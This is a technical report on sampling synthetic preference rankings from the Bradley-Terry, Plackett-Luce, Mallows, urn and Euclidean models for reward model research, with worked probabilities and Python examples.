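# Synthetic Ranked Preference Data for Training and Testing Reward Models

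## What synthetic rankings are and what they are for

Synthetic ranked preference data are orderings of candidate responses that a researcher samples from a specified probability model instead of collecting from people. A typical record ranks four answers to one question from best to worst. Language model researchers use these data to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and to test how far those scores can be trusted. Voting researchers also sample artificial rankings to compare methods of combining many people's opinions. AI researchers face the same problem of combining opinions whenever several annotators disagree about the same responses.

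### How comparisons become a reward model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask annotators to judge them. Annotators can pick the better of two responses, rate each one separately or rank the whole list (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Almost everyone trains on pairs, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF.

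A reward model is usually a language model with a different last step. An ordinary language model ends by computing probabilities for the next word. A reward model ends with a single weighted sum over the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and the result is one number, the reward. Training shifts the weights until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. For that, developers need a formula that turns two rewards into a chance of winning. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

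P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and collects derivations of the formula. One derivation starts from the assumption that odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. This assumption is convenient, but people's choices need not follow it.

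For each labelled pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. With a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 otherwise. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and the simplest method in Xiao and Zhu averages the loss over all six. After training, developers use the reward model to score each new response on its own. They use the scores either to train the language model further or to keep the highest-scoring of n sampled responses, a method called best-of-n.

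### Why the errors are hard to measure

Nobody has a record of people's true preferences to compare with a reward model's scores, so developers hold back some of the human comparisons and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score. That count mixes the reward model's mistakes with the annotators' noise. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes and every pair has a true gap of 1, a reward model with exactly the right scores would still disagree with 27% of the labels. An accuracy of 70% could therefore come from a nearly perfect reward model tested on noisy labels or a mediocre one tested on clean labels.

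Adding more labels improves an estimate's precision only slowly. Estimating a single 73% win chance to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 840 independent judgements of the same pair. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and buyers throw away much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. This kind of expense held up research on overoptimisation, in which a language model's answers get worse by the true standard because developers have optimised it too hard against an imperfect reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that researchers had often seen the effect but had not measured it carefully.

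There may also be no fixed preference to find. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choice is complicated. The lecture leaves open whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal. It also describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy", because developers care about the final language model, and a reward model that predicts choices better can still lead to a worse one.

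### What a known truth makes possible

In a synthetic experiment, the researcher first fixes the true rewards, or the true order, and then samples labels from them. The researcher trains the reward model only on these labels. Because the true rewards or order are known, the researcher can find the model's errors by comparing its scores with them.

With synthetic rankings, the quantity of data is no longer much of a constraint. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 300,000 comparisons for training. For evaluation, it used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or more than a million responses with a known true score. Paying people to score that many responses would probably be impractical.

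Researchers can also change one thing while keeping everything else fixed. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on noiseless labels, then repeated the training from the same starting weights, on the same pairs in the same order, but with random noise that altered 33.6% of the labels. Even a perfect copy of the true reward would have agreed with only 66.4% of the noisy labels, so a raw accuracy figure means little by itself. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a similar control experiment in a physics simulator, where the environment's reward serves as the truth and researchers set the amount of noise. Researchers can also vary how much annotators disagree, by giving them all the same preference order or splitting them into groups with opposite preferences, and test which methods still work well.

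The weakness of synthetic rankings is that the researcher invents the true ranking. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that simulated feedback misses the systematic biases of real people. It cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. In the paper's own experiment, unlike simulated raters, people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar true reward. Even so, the paper's method did about as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. This result is encouraging for that method on control tasks but provides little evidence about language models.

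### Three things called synthetic preferences

In research on voting, the ranked items are usually labels with no text attached. Researchers draw the rankings from probability models called statistical cultures. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed 163 conference papers and found that 62.3% of the experiments on ranked ballots used synthetic data alone. The simplest culture is impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. It was the only source of data in 16.2% of the papers, and Boehmer and colleagues consider it highly unrealistic.

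Work on reward models more often starts from real text. A language model writes the responses, and they are scored by a gold reward model, which is a fixed reward model that stands in for human judgement. To turn the scores into labels, Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. Others draw the winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the lower-scoring response sometimes wins. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulator of human feedback this way, using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

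People also use the name "synthetic rankings" for labels that a language model produces when a developer asks it which of two responses is better. This report uses the name only for rankings with a known source, either a probability model over abstract items or a gold reward model over real responses. Labels from a language model are easy to confuse with labels from a gold reward model because software produces both, but the gold reward model's scores are correct by definition inside the experiment. When a language model acts as judge, the right answer is unknown, so its mistakes are as hard to measure as an annotator's, and the experimenter doesn't set how often they occur.

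### Rankings, profiles and majority cycles

Take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and three annotators who order them from best to worst:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: A, C, B

Each line is a ranking, a strict order without ties. The three lines together form a profile. With n for the number of responses and m for the number of annotators, both are 3 here. (Voting papers often use the letters the other way round, as Boehmer and colleagues do.)

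The swap distance between two rankings, which statisticians call the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs they order differently. It equals the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Annotators 1 and 3 differ only on the order of B and C, so their distance is 1. Annotators 1 and 2 agree only on that pair, so their distance is 2. Annotators 2 and 3 have opposite rankings, so their distance is 3, the maximum for three responses. For n responses, the maximum is n(n − 1)/2.

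Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, and two of the three prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If annotator 3 swaps A and C, so that their ranking becomes C, A, B, majorities still prefer A to B and B to C, but two annotators now prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, so this single swap leaves the profile without a Condorcet winner.

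A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because no three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. When researchers fit Bradley-Terry rewards to a set of comparisons, the outcomes matter only through each response's total wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1963 result. In the original profile A has four wins, B three and C two, and the fitted rewards follow that order. After the swap each response has three wins, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts an even chance for every pair, although annotators split 2 to 1 on each.

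One annotator can also produce a cycle by chance. If A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a simulated annotator judges each pair separately with the Bradley-Terry formula, the three judgments form a cycle about 13% of the time, and no ranking fits them. Researchers who want whole rankings therefore use models that always yield a complete order, such as Plackett-Luce and Mallows.

### What each use needs from the data

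A reward model learns to connect features of a response's text with a high score, so an ordering of the letters A, B and C can't train one unless each letter has a response attached. Training also requires many comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The source of the labels should probably also be more complicated than the model that learns from them. Asghari and colleagues trained models with 9 billion parameters on choices from a simulator built on a much larger model. They reason that human choices may also reflect behaviour more complex than a language model's, so results from this setup are more likely to carry over to human choices.

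To test a reward model, an experimenter needs the true reward of any response the model might rank first, including responses that were never in the training data. Best-of-n with a large n selects rare, extreme responses that a stored set of labels on ordinary pairs doesn't cover, so the experimenter must be able to run the gold reward model to score them. Such a test measures success only by the gold reward model's standard. Asghari and colleagues use one simulator both to supply the training choices and to score the finished language models, so their win rates measure how well a model's responses match the simulator's preferences. Abstract items are enough if the question is only whether a fitting method recovers known rewards from noisy comparisons.

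Testing aggregation rules, the methods that combine many annotators' rankings into one result, requires profiles, a true order to recover, and disagreement that resembles human disagreement, but no text. Voting researchers have not always used such data. In their survey, Boehmer and colleagues describe a group of experiments in which at most 50 sources rank a larger number of items, typically so that a rule can recover an objective order of quality. Experimenters usually generated these rankings from impartial culture and rarely from the Mallows model, which Boehmer and colleagues consider the natural choice. Because impartial culture contains no order of quality, experiments on it can show how fast two rules run or how often they agree, but not which of them comes closer to the truth.

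## Generating rankings from a shared order of quality

The simplest way to simulate annotators is to assume that the responses have one true order of quality and that every annotator reports it with some mistakes. Researchers mostly do this with a Plackett-Luce model, which starts from a reward for each response, or a Mallows model, which starts from an order alone. In the basic version of both, all annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, so they disagree because of mistakes rather than differences in taste.

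### The Plackett-Luce model

A Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. The annotator picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on until one response remains. Each response has a weight, which is the exponential of its reward. At every step, the chance of picking a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still available. If r₁ is the reward of the response in first place, r₂ the reward of the one in second place, and so on, the ranking has probability

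P(ranking) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ)) × exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ)) × … × exp(rₙ₋₁) / (exp(rₙ₋₁) + exp(rₙ))

The product has n − 1 factors, because only one response remains for last place. With two responses, the single factor is the Bradley-Terry formula. As in Bradley-Terry, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Take three responses A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A simulated annotator ranks them as follows:

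1. For first place, the annotator picks A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090.
2. If A came first, only the weights 2.72 and 1 remain, so B takes second place with probability 0.731.
3. The remaining response goes last.

The true order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the complete reversal C, B, A has probability 0.024. Neighbouring responses are in the right order 73% of the time, but fewer than half of the rankings are entirely correct. Choices from a shrinking list can never form a cycle, unlike separate judgements of the three pairs.

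### Sampling by adding noise and sorting

A program can also draw the whole ranking at once. *PLR* (2026), a paper on how to order the examples in a language model's prompt, gives the recipe:

1. For each response, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Compute g = −log(−log(u)), using natural logarithms.
3. Add g to the response's reward.
4. Sort the responses by the total, highest first.

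The noise terms g follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.28. Large positive values are more common than large negative ones. Suppose the draws for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The noise terms are then −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37, so the annotator ranks them B, A, C.

Sorting responses by their noisy rewards gives the same distribution of rankings as choosing them one at a time under the Plackett-Luce model. The total r + g equals −log(T), where T = −log(u)/exp(r), so sorting from the highest total is the same as sorting from the smallest T. Each T behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at a constant rate of exp(r), so a response with a higher reward tends to have a smaller T. The chance that a given response has the smallest T is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is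 its Plackett-Luce chance of first place. These waiting times are memoryless, so after the first event happens, the remaining waits for the others have the same distributions as at the start. The second choice therefore follows the same rule among the remaining responses, as do all the later ones.

John Yellott proved in 1977 that if the noise terms are independent, the sorted rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model only when the noise is Gumbel, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains. The noise must also have the same scale for every response, a condition that *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) makes explicit. If a researcher gives long responses noisier scores than short ones, the rankings no longer follow Plackett-Luce.

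The requirement is looser for pairs alone. Hamilton and colleagues collect several noise distributions that all lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. One of them flips the Gumbel noise, so that large negative values become more common than large positive ones. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, this leaves the win probabilities for every pair unchanged. But the probability of the ranking A, C, B rises from 0.179 to 0.216, and that of B, A, C falls from 0.216 to 0.179. Simulated data can therefore match human comparisons on every pair and still give full rankings the wrong probabilities.

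*PLR* recommends the sorting method for drawing many rankings, since choosing one response after another is slow. Sorting also avoids taking exponentials of large rewards, which can exceed the largest number a computer can store. If annotators need to name only their top three out of 16 responses, the program can keep the three highest totals and ignore the rest. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses this shortcut to draw several different outputs from a language model, and notes that its connection to Plackett-Luce isn't widely known.

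Sargood, Gallup and colleagues apply the same construction to generative models in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026). They take groups of candidate outputs, add Gumbel noise to each candidate's gold reward and sort the candidates by the result. They give their method only this order, and it must learn a combination of scores that are easier to obtain, to use in place of the gold reward.

### Setting the noise with a temperature

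The Gumbel noise has a fixed size, so the amount of disagreement depends on how far apart the rewards are. To control it, researchers divide all the rewards by a positive number τ, called the temperature, before applying the formula. Multiplying the noise by τ and leaving the rewards alone gives the same rankings. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the effect is large:

| Temperature τ | A comes first | True order A, B, C | Full reversal C, B, A |
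| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.764 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.486 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.315 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.193 | 0.143 |

As τ approaches 0, every annotator reports the true order. As τ grows, the probability of each of the six rankings approaches 1/6, which is impartial culture.

Rewards from a gold reward model require a choice of temperature because the scale of the model's scores is an arbitrary result of how its developers trained it. At a temperature of 1, if typical gaps between responses are around 10, the better response has a win chance above 99.99% and the simulated annotators hardly ever disagree. If typical gaps are around 0.1, the win chance is about 52% and the rankings are close to random. The temperature can also differ between annotators, so that careful and careless annotators report the same underlying order with different amounts of noise.

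### Removing a response leaves the odds alone

Plackett-Luce satisfies the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that, under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. In the example, A's chance of first place is 2.72 times B's. If C is removed, A beats B with probability 0.731 and loses with probability 0.269, which is the same ratio. The property extends to whole rankings. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B) add up to 0.731, the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

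A researcher can therefore sample one ranking of 16 responses and remove 12 of them, and the order of the remaining four has the same distribution as a fresh ranking of those four. A researcher can also add responses to an experiment without changing the preference probabilities for any pair already in it. If Plackett-Luce is the right model, rewards estimated from pairs are also enough to generate whole rankings.

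The axiom is less plausible when some responses are nearly identical, which can easily happen when one language model answers the same prompt several times. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, so each comes first half the time. If we add a copy of A, Plackett-Luce gives all three responses an equal chance of first place, so B's chance drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But an annotator who prefers B to A will presumably prefer it to both copies of A, so B should still come first about half the time. Plackett-Luce lowers B's chance because its noise is independent, which gives the two copies separate chances to be overrated. Removing near-duplicates before sampling is probably the easiest fix.

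### The Mallows model

Colin Mallows proposed a model in 1957 that needs no rewards. It has a central order, which serves as the truth, and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. Every pair that a ranking orders differently from the central order multiplies the ranking's probability by φ:

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φⁿ⁻¹)

Here d is the swap distance between the ranking and the central order, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 0, only the central order can occur. If φ is 1, distance has no effect, Z equals the number of possible rankings, and the model becomes impartial culture.

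With three responses and φ = 0.5, the normalizing constant is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The true order has probability 1/2.625 = 0.381. Two rankings are one adjacent swap away, with probability 0.190 each, and two are two swaps away, with probability 0.095 each. The full reversal is three swaps away and has probability 0.048.

Lu and Boutilier (2014) retell Mallows's explanation of the formula in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*. A judge compares every pair of items separately and gets each pair wrong with the same probability p, which must be below one half. If the answers form a consistent ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again. The reported rankings follow a Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = 0.5 corresponds to a judge who gets each pair wrong with probability one third.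 The main assumption is that the judge is as likely to confuse the best response with the worst as with the second best, though discarding cycles changes these odds in the reported rankings.

However, this procedure is impractical for sampling long rankings. With φ = 0.5 and three responses, the judge has to start again after 22% of attempts. With ten responses, only about one attempt in 280,000 produces a consistent ranking.

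Anyone copying a value of φ from a paper should check the formula first. Boehmer and colleagues, who found the Mallows model in 28.5% of the papers in their survey, point out that some authors write the probability as proportional to exp(−φd) instead. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) does this. In that notation, a larger φ means less noise, and a value of 0.5 corresponds to 0.607 in the notation used here. Confusing the two would change the probability of the true order in the example from 0.381 to 0.315, an error small enough to go unnoticed.

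### Sampling Mallows by repeated insertion

Programs usually sample Mallows rankings with a method that Jean-Paul Doignon and colleagues published in 2004, the repeated insertion model. It takes the responses in their central order, best first, and inserts them one at a time into a growing list. The i-th response goes into position j of the list with probability

φ^(i − j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i − 1))

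The most likely position is the bottom, where the response belongs, and each step further up is less likely by a factor of φ. For three responses and φ = 0.5:

1. Start the list with A.
2. Insert B below A with probability 0.667, or above A with probability 0.333.
3. Insert C at the bottom with probability 0.571, in the middle with probability 0.286, or at the top with probability 0.143.

The true order requires both B and C to go to the bottom, which has probability 0.667 × 0.571 = 0.381. The full reversal requires both to go to the top, which has probability 0.333 × 0.143 = 0.048. Both figures match the formula.

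The method works because each inserted response can only pass better ones. Inserting the i-th response at position j therefore creates exactly i − j reversed pairs, and later insertions never change the order of responses already in the list. When the insertion probabilities are multiplied, their numerators give φ^d, where d is the total number of reversed pairs, and their denominators give Z. In Lu and Boutilier's four-item example, inserting the items at positions 1, 1, 2 and 3 turns the central order A, B, C, D into B, C, D, A. B, C and D each passed A, so the swap distance is 3.

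Every attempt produces a usable ranking, and sampling is fast. Lu and Boutilier search for each position from the bottom up and show that the running time grows roughly in proportion to n, or to n² when φ is close to 1. With φ = 0.5, the search takes fewer than two steps per response on average.

### Where the two models part ways

An annotator can also build a Mallows ranking one position at a time, starting from the top, which makes it easier to compare with Plackett-Luce. At each step, the annotator picks the best remaining response with probability proportional to 1, the second best with probability proportional to φ, the third best with φ², and so on. For the first choice, this is the same as a Plackett-Luce model with evenly spaced rewards. With φ = 0.5, the reward gap between neighbours is ln 2, or about 0.69. The table compares the two models, with the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and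 0 in the last column.

| Ranking | Reversed pairs | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Plackett-Luce, rewards 1.39, 0.69, 0 | Plackett-Luce, rewards 2, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.024 |

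The matched models give different probabilities only to the two rankings that start with B. After ranking B first, the Mallows annotator picks A over C with probability 0.667, as for any two neighbours, because A and C are now the best and second best of the remaining items. The Plackett-Luce annotator picks A with probability 0.8, because the reward gap between A and C is still 1.39.

With more than two responses, the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models give different win rates for pairs that are not neighbours in the central order. In a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, the better response wins 67% of the time against a neighbour, 76% against a response two positions away, and 93% against one five positions away. In the matching Plackett-Luce model, the figures are 67%, 80% and 97%. For a given φ, the Mallows figures depend only on how far apart the two responses are in the central order. *Human-AI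 Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* lists the formula for them among other properties of the Mallows model.

The models differ much more when quality is uneven. Suppose A and B are excellent, with rewards of 5 and 4.9, and C is a failure with a reward of 0. Under Plackett-Luce, A beats B 52% of the time, and each of them beats C more than 99% of the time. A Mallows model has only one noise setting, φ, for the whole list. To make A and B this close, φ has to be about 0.9, and then A beats C only 54% of the time. Setting φ low enough to keep C at the bottom would make A a clear winner over B, so a Mallows model can't represent a list with two nearly equal items at the top and an obvious loser.

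Mallows also lacks the subset property. In Mallows rankings of A, B and C with φ = 0.5, A is above C 76% of the time, and removing B afterwards doesn't change that. But in new rankings generated from just A and C with the same φ, A is first only 67% of the time. Removing C instead would not create a mismatch, because A and B are adjacent in the shared order with or without C. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, describe the same effect in terms of adding responses. Increasing n at a fixed φ amounts to adding a response worse than all the existing ones. They recommend a rescaled noise setting, norm-φ, for experiments in which n changes.

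### Strong stochastic transitivity

Despite these differences, both models satisfy the same consistency condition on pairs. Write P(A, B) for the probability that an annotator ranks A above B. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, for any three responses,

if P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A, C) ≥ the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).

If annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) compares this requirement with two weaker ones. In this example, moderate stochastic transitivity would require only more than 60%, and weak stochastic transitivity would require only 50%.

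In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) state the strong condition differently. If A is better than B in the true order, then A must do at least as well as B against every other response. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that the two versions are equivalent.

Bradley-Terry satisfies the condition because reward gaps add up. If A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both zero or more. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap means a higher win chance, so P(A, C) is at least as high as P(A, B) and P(B, C). With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 73%, and P(A, C) is 88%. Plackett-Luce also satisfies the condition, because it gives every pair its Bradley-Terry probability, whatever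 else is in the list. Mallows does too, because the better response's win chance rises with the number of positions between the two.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, each simulated annotator is more likely than not to order any given pair correctly, as long as some signal remains. In a large enough group, the majority will then order every pair correctly, so majority cycles disappear. Neither model is suitable for an experiment on lasting cycles unless the researcher adds real disagreement between annotators.

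Preferences can satisfy the condition without coming from a single score. In any model where the chance of winning depends on the difference in scores, a stronger preference for item 1 over item 2 than for item 3 over item 4 implies a stronger preference for item 1 over item 3 than for item 2 over item 4, because both mean that the scores of items 1 and 4 add up to more than those of items 2 and 3. Shah and colleagues give a counterexample with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the two differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose mostly by comfort. They choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, but they choose car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time.

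Annotators might behave like this with chatbot answers, for example by rejecting any answer with a serious factual error and judging the others on style. Shah and colleagues prove that for every n of at least 4, some sets of strongly transitive preferences differ from every single-score model by at least a fixed average amount. Collecting more comparisons would not remove that error. Plackett-Luce can't generate such preferences, and neither can Mallows, in which a response's position effectively serves as its score. A later section covers the evidence on whether real annotators satisfy strong stochastic transitivity at all.

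### Which model suits language model responses

Plackett-Luce is the more natural choice when a gold reward model has scored the responses. It uses the sizes of the score gaps, not just the order of the responses, so responses with close scores often swap ranks and terrible ones stay at the bottom. It also works for prompts with different numbers of responses. Four nearly tied responses produce more disagreement between rankings than one excellent response and three bad ones, which seems true of human annotators too.

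Plackett-Luce rankings may be too convenient as test data. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which these rankings follow exactly on every pair. An experiment that uses both therefore gives the reward model the correct description of the annotators' noise, which it wouldn't have with human annotators. Mallows rankings around the same true order can help check how much the result depends on this advantage.

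The Mallows model makes more sense when there are no rewards, or when a researcher trusts the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Its single noise setting controls how many pairs tend to be reversed. The model also suits tests of aggregation rules. Under Mallows noise, the order most likely to be true is the one with the smallest total swap distance to the annotators' rankings, so experimenters can compare other rules' results with that order.

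Some evidence suggests that ignoring the gaps can help in training. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best two of five responses to each prompt, comparing a loss derived from Plackett-Luce choices with one derived from a Mallows-type model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4-Turbo, the Mallows-type loss reached a win rate of 53.0% and the Plackett-Luce loss 47.7%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the win rates were 37.2% and 35.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order alone makes training more robust to noise and to choosing the wrong statistical model.

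This is weak evidence that the Mallows model describes human annotators, because a reward model supplied all the training labels in the experiment. Tang and Feng also replaced swap distance with a different measure, under which the better of two responses wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart they are in the shared order. In the standard Mallows model, that probability applies only to adjacent responses.

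Researchers with real rankings can fit both models before simulating more. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this with an AI judge's 15,000 rankings of five language models. To fit Mallows, it tried all 120 possible central orders, then chose the φ that made the data most likely. The same central order fit best in all 1,000 resamples of the data. Trying every order is easy with five items, but ten items have 3.6 million possible orders.

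The choice of model won't always matter. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for ranking AI agents from a limited number of test results. For each task, the study generated a separate ranking of the agents that varied randomly around a known true order, then measured how quickly each method recovered that order. The main experiments used Mallows, and a repeat with Plackett-Luce gave consistent results. Generating data from both models takes little compute, so it's reasonable to expect other studies to run the same check. A conclusion that holds under only one of them probably depends on how that model treats reward gaps.

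### Software

Boehmer and colleagues released a free Python package, prefsampling, together with their survey of voting experiments. It samples from both models, and the following lines draw 1,000 rankings of three responses from each:

```python
from math import exp
from prefsampling.ordinal import mallows, plackett_luce

pl_rankings = plackett_luce(1000, 3, [exp(2), exp(1), exp(0)], seed=1)
mallows_rankings = mallows(1000, 3, 0.5, seed=1)
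```

The first number is the number of annotators, and the second is the number of responses. According to prefsampling's *Quick Start*, each ranking is a list of response numbers, best first, with numbering starting at 0. Setting the seed makes the sample reproducible.

The Plackett-Luce function takes weights, not rewards, so the code first applies the exponential to the rewards. prefsampling's *Plackett-Luce Models* page specifies that every weight must be positive, so entering the raw rewards 2, 1 and 0 causes an error. Entering 3, 2 and 1 is more dangerous because the program runs normally, but the first response beats the second 60% of the time instead of the 73% that a reward gap of 1 should give. To use a temperature, researchers divide the rewards by τ before taking the exponential.

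The Mallows function samples rankings by repeated insertion. The central order is 0, 1, 2 and so on by default, but prefsampling's *Mallows’ Models* page describes options for supplying a different one or having the program pick one at random. The random option is awkward for testing because the function returns only the sampled rankings, not the central order. An experimenter who needs to know the central order should draw it separately, save it, and pass it to the function.

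## Generating rankings from annotators who disagree

The models in the previous section assume that all annotators try to report the same order. But one annotator may want short answers and another thorough ones, and neither is making a mistake. To simulate such annotators, researchers need models in which preferences vary from one annotator to another.

### Impartial culture

A program samples from the impartial culture model by shuffling the responses separately for each annotator. Each annotator is equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, and there is no parameter to set. Someone reading the rankings can't tell whether the annotators answered at random or have real preferences spread evenly across all possible rankings.

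These rankings are a useful control because they contain nothing for a reward model to learn. A model trained on them should predict new comparisons correctly about half the time. If it does clearly better, test labels have probably leaked into the training data.

### The urn model

The Pólya-Eggenberger urn model also starts from a uniform choice, but it makes annotators' rankings resemble each other. The urn initially contains one slip for each of the n! possible rankings.

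1. An annotator draws a slip at random and reports the ranking on it.
2. The slip goes back into the urn with α × n! extra copies.
3. The next annotator draws from the fuller urn.

The parameter α is called the contagion. With three responses and α = 0.5, the urn starts with six slips. If the first annotator draws B, C, A, that slip goes back with three copies. Four of the nine slips now read B, C, A, so the second annotator repeats the first one's ranking with probability 0.444, compared with 0.167 under impartial culture. The model is the same as impartial culture when α is 0, and as α grows towards infinity, the probability that everyone copies the first annotator approaches 1.

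A program can simulate the urn without storing it, which matters because the urn for 16 responses would start with about 21 trillion slips. After k annotators, the original slips make up 1/(1 + kα) of the total, so the program can draw a new random ranking with that probability and otherwise copy the ranking of a randomly chosen earlier annotator.

Large values of α produce very few different rankings. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* that 1,000 voters with α = 1, a common choice, produce at most about 7.5 different rankings on average. By the same formula, the average for α = 0.05 is at most about 79. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) used α = 0.05 because the much higher values in earlier work made the votes too similar.

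The notation varies, as it does for the Mallows φ. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) uses α for the raw number of extra copies. Five responses have 120 possible rankings, so α = 10 in that paper corresponds to α = 10/120 ≈ 0.083 here.

*Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) interprets the urn as social influence, with each new person imitating an existing one. Annotators who work separately can't imitate each other, so here the urn is just a way to produce blocs of opinion. The blocs are too uniform, because two people with similar tastes would rarely rank 16 responses in exactly the same order. The popular rankings are also random, so they have no connection to the content of the responses.

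### Annotators and responses as points

Euclidean models give disagreement a reason. Every response and every annotator is a point in space, and each annotator ranks the responses from nearest to farthest. In one dimension, the points could be lengths. Suppose A has 100 words, B has 200 and C has 400, and each annotator has a preferred length:

| Preferred length | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Under 150 words | A, B, C |
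| 150 to 250 words | B, A, C |
| 250 to 300 words | B, C, A |
| Over 300 words | C, B, A |

The ranking changes at the midpoint between each pair of responses. Because B lies between the other two responses, no annotator ranks it last, so two of the six possible rankings never occur. Ten responses on a line form 45 pairs, so they allow at most 46 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

The main parameter is the number of dimensions. Researchers usually draw all the points uniformly from an interval, a square or a cube, though some use a circle or the surface of a sphere. Faliszewski and colleagues found that going from an interval to a cube makes the rankings look more like those from impartial culture, while points on a circle produce quite polarised groups.

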